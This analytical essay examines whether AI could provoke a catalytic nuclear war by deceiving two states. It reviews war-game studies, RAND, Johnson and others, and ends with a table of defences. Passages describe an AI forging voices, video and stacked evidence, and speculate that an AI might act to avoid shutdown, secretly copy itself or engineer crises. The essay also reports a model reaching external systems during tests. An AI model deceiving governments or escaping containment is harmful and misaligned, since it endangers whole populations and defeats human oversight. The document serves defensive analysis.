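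None of these models could request more information before answering, though that would often be an adviser's best response to a doubtful report. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model cannot determine by itself whether its information is true or important context is missing. It adds that speed, often considered an advantage of AI, can be a weakness in a crisis that leaders need to slow down.

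Studies like these show the direction of a factor's effect more reliably than they show how often an outcome would occur. It is believable that deadlines encourage escalation and communication discourages it, because the direction of these effects held across several models and fits what the strategists expected. The percentages, however, depend on the scoring, the options offered and the wording. The rates also can't be used as the chance that a real leader would launch, because the human players had no family in the target area and the models had nothing to lose.

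### The missing third party

No published study appears to test a hidden third party directly, with either people or models. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* included games with more than two players, and war became more common, occurring in 81.3 per cent of those games, but the extra players acted openly. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game between two models, includes an early-warning signal that could be used to test whether a warning provokes a counter-launch. However, a player receives the signal only while it can see an enemy missile silo, and no player received one in any recorded match.

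A direct test would put two teams in separate rooms, each governing a nuclear state in the same crisis, with a hotline between them. In some games the referees would introduce a false signal from a third party that neither team knew about. In others they would introduce a technical fault, a real attack by the rival, or nothing. Without the real attacks, players would soon learn that they could safely ignore every alarm. The referees would regularly record how likely each team thought an attack was, whom it blamed and what it had ordered. These records would show which of the five links broke. The referees could repeat the games with more vulnerable forces, or with the hotline cut.

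The main obstacle is recruiting enough players. Suppose a forged signal raised the share of games with nuclear use from 5 to 20 per cent. Researchers would need about 75 games with the signal and 75 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. With two teams per game, testing a single kind of signal would take 300 teams, more than twice as many as Schneider and colleagues assembled. Measuring whether players believed the signal and whom they blamed would take fewer games, because players would change their minds much more often than they would launch. Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but researchers would still have to run some of the same games with experienced officials to check whether the models respond as people do.

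## Assessments of AI as the third party

In the war games, language models played national leaders. An AI system that set two nuclear powers against each other from outside would have a very different role, and people who write about it often conflate three claims. The first is that a human catalyst, such as a terrorist group or a government, could use AI as a tool to forge a video or break into a network. The second is that AI inside a country's own military systems could make that country easier to fool, whoever does the fooling. The third and boldest is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could itself try to start the war.

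Most published work treats AI as a tool or a weak point rather than as the third party. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, outline six ways in which using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons could increase the danger. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new pathways to nuclear use among the risks of commercial technology. Even in writing about runaway AI progress, people usually start the war. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that very fast development could upset the balance between nuclear powers, for example because governments cannot trust each other's promises or see what the other side has. A third party could more easily provoke a war under these conditions, but the war the essay describes could start without one.

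### Johnson's argument

*‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) revived a scenario that Johnson acknowledged many people considered unworkable. He argued that digital deception is becoming easier for a third party than obtaining a nuclear weapon or even a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. If he is right, the lack of a bomb, which ruled out almost every possible catalyst in Kahn's day, is no longer much of an obstacle. The Modern War Institute article about faked launcher movements and fake video of commanders is Johnson's own shorter version of the argument.

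He blames information overload, automation and disinformation, and expects each to make the others worse. Modern sensors and networks collect far more data than officers can check, and the US Navy has reported being overwhelmed by its own data. Overloaded people rely on quick, intuitive judgements and tend to see what they expect. Militaries then use software to sort the data, and tired officers may accept its output without understanding its limits, a habit known as automation bias. AI also makes fake recordings and images cheaper to produce and more convincing, so more of what reaches those officers may be forged.

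Johnson's two real examples are modest, and he reports no military response to either. In 2014 people in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, received text messages warning of toxic fumes from an explosion at a chemical plant. There had been no explosion, but fake news pages repeated the story, and a YouTube video showed a supposed Islamic State fighter beside footage of a blast. In 2017 a fake video on Russian social media showed an American B-52 accidentally dropping a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. Johnson also cites research suggesting that people accept a fake because it fits their existing beliefs rather than because they are gullible. A fake that is easy to debunk can therefore still fool someone, as the 2008 hoax call fooled a president who already feared an Indian attack.

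His most interesting idea is the "double-sided" attack, in which the catalyst deceives both countries and each blames the other. This could defeat the best check available to an innocent government. Schelling wanted each side to check whether the other was behaving as if a war had begun. If only one side has been fooled, the other's bombers are still on the ground, which is reassuring. If both have been fooled, each sends up its bombers as a precaution, and the other sees real bombers that seem to confirm the forgery. The catalyst has to deceive both countries, but deceiving one may be enough to help deceive the other.

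Johnson shows that such a plot is conceivable but does not estimate how likely it is. He says the danger is greatest under "irrational (or sub-rational) conditions", and his scenarios tend to skim over the decision to fight, much as Schelling complained that novelists did. In the scenario with faked launcher movements, a state cannot verify the images and strikes first under pressure from its generals. But a state with its own satellites would check for itself, and one without them might be unable to check but would also have trouble finding the launchers it meant to destroy. Johnson allows for other endings, in which software exposes the fake or the accused state explains itself through a private channel.

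### AI inside the target's own systems

A catalyst could use a hacked weapon to carry out a real attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, use the term "catalytic escalation" for a case in which a third party takes over one state's military system and attacks another state with it. They were considering uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft and submarines, which would have nobody on board to disconnect the controls. Forensic evidence would point to the weapon's owner, as it would with a stolen warhead.

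Horowitz and colleagues thought this an unlikely worst case, and few countries seem eager to build the weapons that would make it possible. In 2016 the general in charge of American bombers said he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. The main exception is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo with no crew. At its reported top speed, it would take about 41 hours to get from the strait between Greenland and Iceland to New York. If a third party launched it and Russia noticed, Russia would have more than a day to tell the United States, but radio works badly under water and recalling the torpedo might be impossible.

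Software that only advises people is much more common, and it can mislead them without any hacking. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted radar systems that were wrong. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". People can also trust software too little. In forecasting experiments cited by Horowitz and colleagues, participants preferred human judgement to an algorithm they had watched do better, and after a mistake they lost faith in the algorithm more quickly than in a person.

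People have little chance to learn how far to trust nuclear warning software. It may work perfectly through years of peace, and leaders may take this as proof that it would recognize an attack, even though it has never had to. In 1983 the Soviet system reported five nonexistent missiles with its highest level of confidence, while Petrov put the odds that they were real at about even. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states that doubt their second-strike forces to be the most willing to automate, because they have the least time. Those states would also launch on weaker evidence, so reliance on automation and a low threshold for launching are likely to occur together.

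RAND held three workshops on these questions in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) sorted the experts' views on the period to 2040 into three camps. "Complacents" thought that AI able to upset the nuclear balance would be too hard to build. "Alarmists" thought it could be built and should have no part in nuclear war. "Subversionists" focused mainly on how an enemy might trick AI by hacking it, tampering with its training data or feeding it misleading inputs.

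The subversionists' worry applies most directly to a third party. The workshops discussed an AI that would advise leaders on whether to escalate but have no connection to the launchers. It could reduce human error if it worked well, but if an outsider could influence its inputs, leaders might believe a false report because they trusted the system. Trickery can also help the defence, and some of the AI researchers expected states to protect their mobile missiles by fooling the software that searches for them.

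Geist and Lohn add that an AI system can be dangerous because of what a rival believes about it. If a country believes that its neighbour has software that can find all of the country's missiles, it will expect to lose far more by waiting, even if the software is useless. A catalyst could exploit this without faking an attack, because a false story about such software would make the country willing to strike on weaker suspicion.

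Militaries are adopting AI faster outside their nuclear forces than within them. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (2025), writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argue that this also affects the risk of nuclear war, because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. American early-warning satellites, for instance, watch for both kinds of attack. In one of Chernavskikh and Palayer's examples, a state uses AI in a cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. They were discussing rival states, but an unidentified third party could cause the same misunderstanding.

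AI could also make a target harder to fool. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes faster analysis of warning data as a way to give leaders more time, but with a risk of false positives. Shaw and colleagues list improved warning confidence among the opportunities. The benefit depends largely on whether the software adds a separate check or merges existing ones into a single judgement, as does the data fusion that interests Chinese researchers.

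### RAND's extinction study

RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to treating AI as the instigator. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate warming of the climate, but not whether it would try.

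Vermeer found that the nuclear war scenario supported the hypothesis. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, he wrote, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because people are too widely scattered and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. He considered the other two threats harder to dismiss.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report considers three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could deliberately give AI a role in its decisions to use nuclear weapons, an AI could gain unauthorized control of nuclear systems, or deception could lead people to use the weapons. The deception might be "soft", such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, or "hard", such as manipulated technical data. Soft deception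 closely matches the forged message, and hard deception closely matches the forged warning. The researchers found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

That conclusion offers little reassurance about catalytic war, because it rests largely on how many people would survive rather than on how hard the war would be to start. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign and research group, made a similar complaint in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It reported that the full study treats the deception of people with authority over nuclear weapons as a serious risk, and rules it out as an extinction threat only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

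The group also argued that a hostile AI would need to kill far fewer people to take control. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people. The comparison is a poor guide to catalytic war because Germany could bomb another city and offer to stop, whereas an AI that had tricked two governments into a nuclear war would have no way to end the war in exchange for surrender.

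Vermeer's list of what an AI would need to cause human extinction is more useful here than his conclusion, because a catalyst could succeed with much less. His AI would need the goal of extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human support. A catalyst would need only a smaller goal. It would not need control of the weapons, because the target governments would fire them. It would need to run without human support only if its goals extended beyond the war. The only abilities on the list that it must have are persuasion and concealment, which are also the ones in which AI has advanced furthest.

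### The sceptical reply

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers have spent far too much effort on the possibility of machines launching missiles. No leader, elected or not, wants to hand over the most important decision of their life. A 2024 American law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that year that AI should never have the authority to launch. Only 3 per cent of Americans would trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". A study of more than 9,000 AI projects for which the Chinese military had invited proposals found none about nuclear decisions.

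This is a strong case against the danger of delegation, but a catalyst only needs a human leader to believe something false. A leader too proud to take advice from a machine may still believe a hoax telephone call like the one that fooled Zardari. The same article accepts this, saying that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. It also warns that new manoeuvring missiles could cut decision time to a few minutes, and that hurried leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear.

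Sceptics could make a better argument from history. Forged letters, impersonators and planted news stories are much older than AI, and good ones have never cost a government much. If the difficulty of forgery were the main obstacle to a catalytic war, some government or group would probably have come closer to starting one. The main obstacles seem to be the checks that officials make and the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons, and better forgery does not obviously change either.

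### How capable the AI would have to be

A superintelligence might be able to do almost anything, which makes it a poor subject for analysis. Geist and Lohn excluded it because it would change the world beyond recognition, and concentrated on AI that can do a great deal but still makes mistakes and is worse than people at some things. Here, "modestly capable" can similarly mean a system that is roughly as good as a skilled person at computer work, but is faster and cheaper and can run as many copies at once. It can hold a conversation, imitate a voice, produce video, keep up a false identity for weeks and do competent hacking. It has no weapons, robots or secret access to military networks, and it is no more persuasive than a gifted human con artist.

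In hacking, the best models of 2026 have probably passed this level. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the Anthropic model, announced in April, was significantly better than earlier ones at simulated multi-step attacks. A newer version then completed all of the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year, and the newest models then exceeded that trend too.

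Outside tests, the gains are harder to measure. Chauvin, Barry and colleagues reviewed the public evidence in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a large and real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the trend. They could not tell whether the model was also much better at finding flaws in real software, because spending on the search had surged at the same time. Early users told Axios in May that they still needed people to direct the models and check their results (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026).

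A model can also reach systems its developers did not want it to reach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal hacking tests. The company also paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. The incident is evidence that containment can fail, but not that the model had plans of its own or could have reached a missile-warning centre.

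### The five links

A modestly capable AI could produce a false signal by forging voices, video and identities, but it could not set off a nuclear explosion, because it has no bomb. The 2008 caller had to impersonate a minister himself, on a smuggled phone. An AI could imitate the minister's voice, speak the right language and prepare a different story for each person it called.

Faking a missile attack is far harder than faking a call, because the forger would have to fool satellites and radars at the same time. Skill at attacking ordinary software helps, but success in a simulation is weak evidence that a forger could do this, and no public test provides better evidence. The forger also could not practise on the real warning systems without risking discovery.

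An AI's greatest advantage in making a false threat believable may be the amount of evidence it can forge. It can support one forged message with a matching video, a leaked document and a dozen invented witnesses. Suppose a leader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a threat is real, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the threat is real as if it is not. Three independent pieces should raise his estimate to 75 per cent. If all three come from one forger, they should count as one piece and raise it only to 25 per cent. An official might discover the common source in an hour, but with only ten minutes to decide he might count each report separately.

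Producing more fakes also makes each one less believable. If one threatening clip in ten is genuine, and an aide as skilled as the viewers in the deepfake experiment judges a clip to be genuine, the chance that the aide is right is about 27 per cent. If forgers produce ten times as many fakes, that chance falls to less than 4 per cent. After a few such episodes, leaders will learn to disbelieve almost any recording, including a real warning or a rival's honest explanation.

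A message impersonating an Indian minister automatically implicates India, so an AI would need no further skill to shift the blame. A disguised computer intrusion is harder to pin on a rival, because investigators don't rely only on technical traces. The spread of AI may protect the innocent a little by adding suspects. Every group with a capable model, and perhaps the model itself, is now a suspect after an unexplained message, as each new nuclear state once was after an unexplained explosion.

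**The decision to use nuclear weapons.** An AI outside the government has little power over this decision, apart from choosing when to act. Software can monitor the news continuously and act when two countries are already close to war. But a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 might not come for decades, and companies replace their models far more often than that. An AI that waited would have to keep itself running, or pass its goal on to a successor, without anybody noticing. Less severe crises between India and Pakistan are more frequent, but both countries keep their nuclear weapons several steps from use.

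If one country fires a nuclear weapon, the third party no longer needs to deceive anyone, because the other country is responding to a real attack. Until then, the deception has to survive every attempt by the two governments to talk. An AI could fill public channels with false statements and would benefit from the general distrust of recordings. It would have much more trouble with a dedicated line between the governments, or with satellite pictures showing the rival's forces at rest.

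Some invented figures illustrate how better forgery might raise the risk. Suppose that an attempt without AI has a one-in-ten chance of producing a good signal. The target believes a good signal one time in five, and when it does, it blames the rival half the time. A target that blames the rival uses nuclear weapons one time in a hundred, and the rival answers in kind half the time. One attempt in 20,000 then leads to nuclear war. If AI makes a good signal certain and doubles the chance of belief, the risk is twenty times as high, at one in 1,000. Even then, a target that believes the signal and blames the rival still decides against using nuclear weapons 99 times in 100.

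An AI can also try more than once. If each attempt had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a war, a hundred independent attempts would have nearly a 10 per cent chance. Real attempts would not be independent, because the first exposed forgery would put foreign ministries on guard. An AI that understood this might wait for a good opportunity and try only once.

### Why an AI would want a war

Vermeer writes that developers have already observed AI with the capacity for scheming and deception. None of these assessments reports an AI system trying, on its own initiative, to set two states against each other, so the discussion of motive is speculative. The Cold War objections still provide a way to organize it, because several of them were about what a catalyst had to lose.

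The threat of nuclear retaliation does much less to deter an AI than a state, because an AI has no cities to lose. It still has other things to lose, since its developer can switch it off or retrain it and a government can seize the machines it runs on. These measures would be less of a threat to a model that had secretly copied itself elsewhere. The country where the AI was built or was running would be more exposed than the AI, because a power that had been attacked might hold that country responsible and would know where it is.

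Kahn also found it hard to believe that any government would approve such a reckless plan. Ministers, officers and technicians would have to go along with it, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist. This objection largely doesn't apply to an AI acting alone either, because it wouldn't need their agreement. Someone could still discover the plan by reading the AI's records in time to stop it.

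Lack of control over the war is as serious a problem for an AI as for a state. The fighting might stop after one exchange, or the governments might discover the deception before any fighting began. In either case they would have a strong reason to shut down the AI and similar systems, so an AI that started a war to escape human control could easily end up under much tighter control.

An AI's dependence on infrastructure that a nuclear war would destroy is an even stronger deterrent. AI models need electricity, cooling, network cables, replacement chips and people to maintain them. Many of the largest data centres are in the United States and China, which could be the two countries provoked into war. RAND's researchers wrote of their disease scenario that "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on" would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, and The Sociable's article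 extends the point to all three scenarios. Robots that could run power stations and chip factories would remove this obstacle, but an AI that had them would be more than modestly capable.

An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have good reasons to prevent a large nuclear war. Those reasons would not restrain a system that does not care whether it survives, perhaps because survival is not part of its goal, or one that follows the orders of a person who wants the war. In the second case the AI is a tool again, and the motive that matters is the person's. Johnson mentions people with an "apocalyptic worldview", and the Cold War objections also applied least to human catalysts of this kind.

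It seems more plausible that an AI would want only a crisis, not a war, as may have been true of some of the militants who attacked India. A crisis might keep governments busy or persuade them to relax controls on military AI. It is also far easier to produce than a nuclear war, because no one has to decide to use nuclear weapons. But an AI could misjudge how far the crisis would go, as people have.

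### Which defences work on which link

Johnson groups the possible safeguards into hardening nuclear systems, improving the procedures for command, and limiting the consequences once something has gone wrong. He does not think that any combination can remove the risk. Sorting them by link shows more clearly what each could stop:

| Link | Defence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producing the signal | Secure warning networks; AI companies that contain and monitor their models | Other forgers, human or artificial, remain |
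| Belief | Calling back on a known line; sensors that fail in different ways | Staff skip checks when they are frightened |
| Blame | Time for intelligence work; a direct question to the accused government | The victim may not trust the answer |
| Decision | Forces that can survive an attack; a "wait for impact" option | Costly, and slow to build |
| Reply | Hotlines and visible restraint | Both governments have to use them |

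Containment by AI companies is the only defence in the table aimed specifically at an AI that acts for itself, and it does not stop a human who has his own model. The defences listed below it work against any catalyst, including one who uses no AI. They also help when a faulty chip causes a false alarm, so a government can find them worth the money even if it doubts that an AI would scheme.

Checking a caller's identity is by far the easiest safeguard. It reportedly stopped the 2008 hoaxer in Delhi and Washington, and better voice forgery would not defeat a return call to a number the caller did not supply. Johnson also suggests that officials could use social media to check government reports independently. That seems risky now that one forger can fake both a report and the witness posts that appear to confirm it.

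SIPRI says just over half of the nuclear states have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. These pledges prevent a machine from ordering a nuclear strike, but not from deceiving the person who gives the order. Some experts have also proposed a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. This would restrain governments that kept their word, but Johnson points out that it would do little about groups that had never signed it. It would also do little about an AI acting on its own, which would not be a party to the ban.
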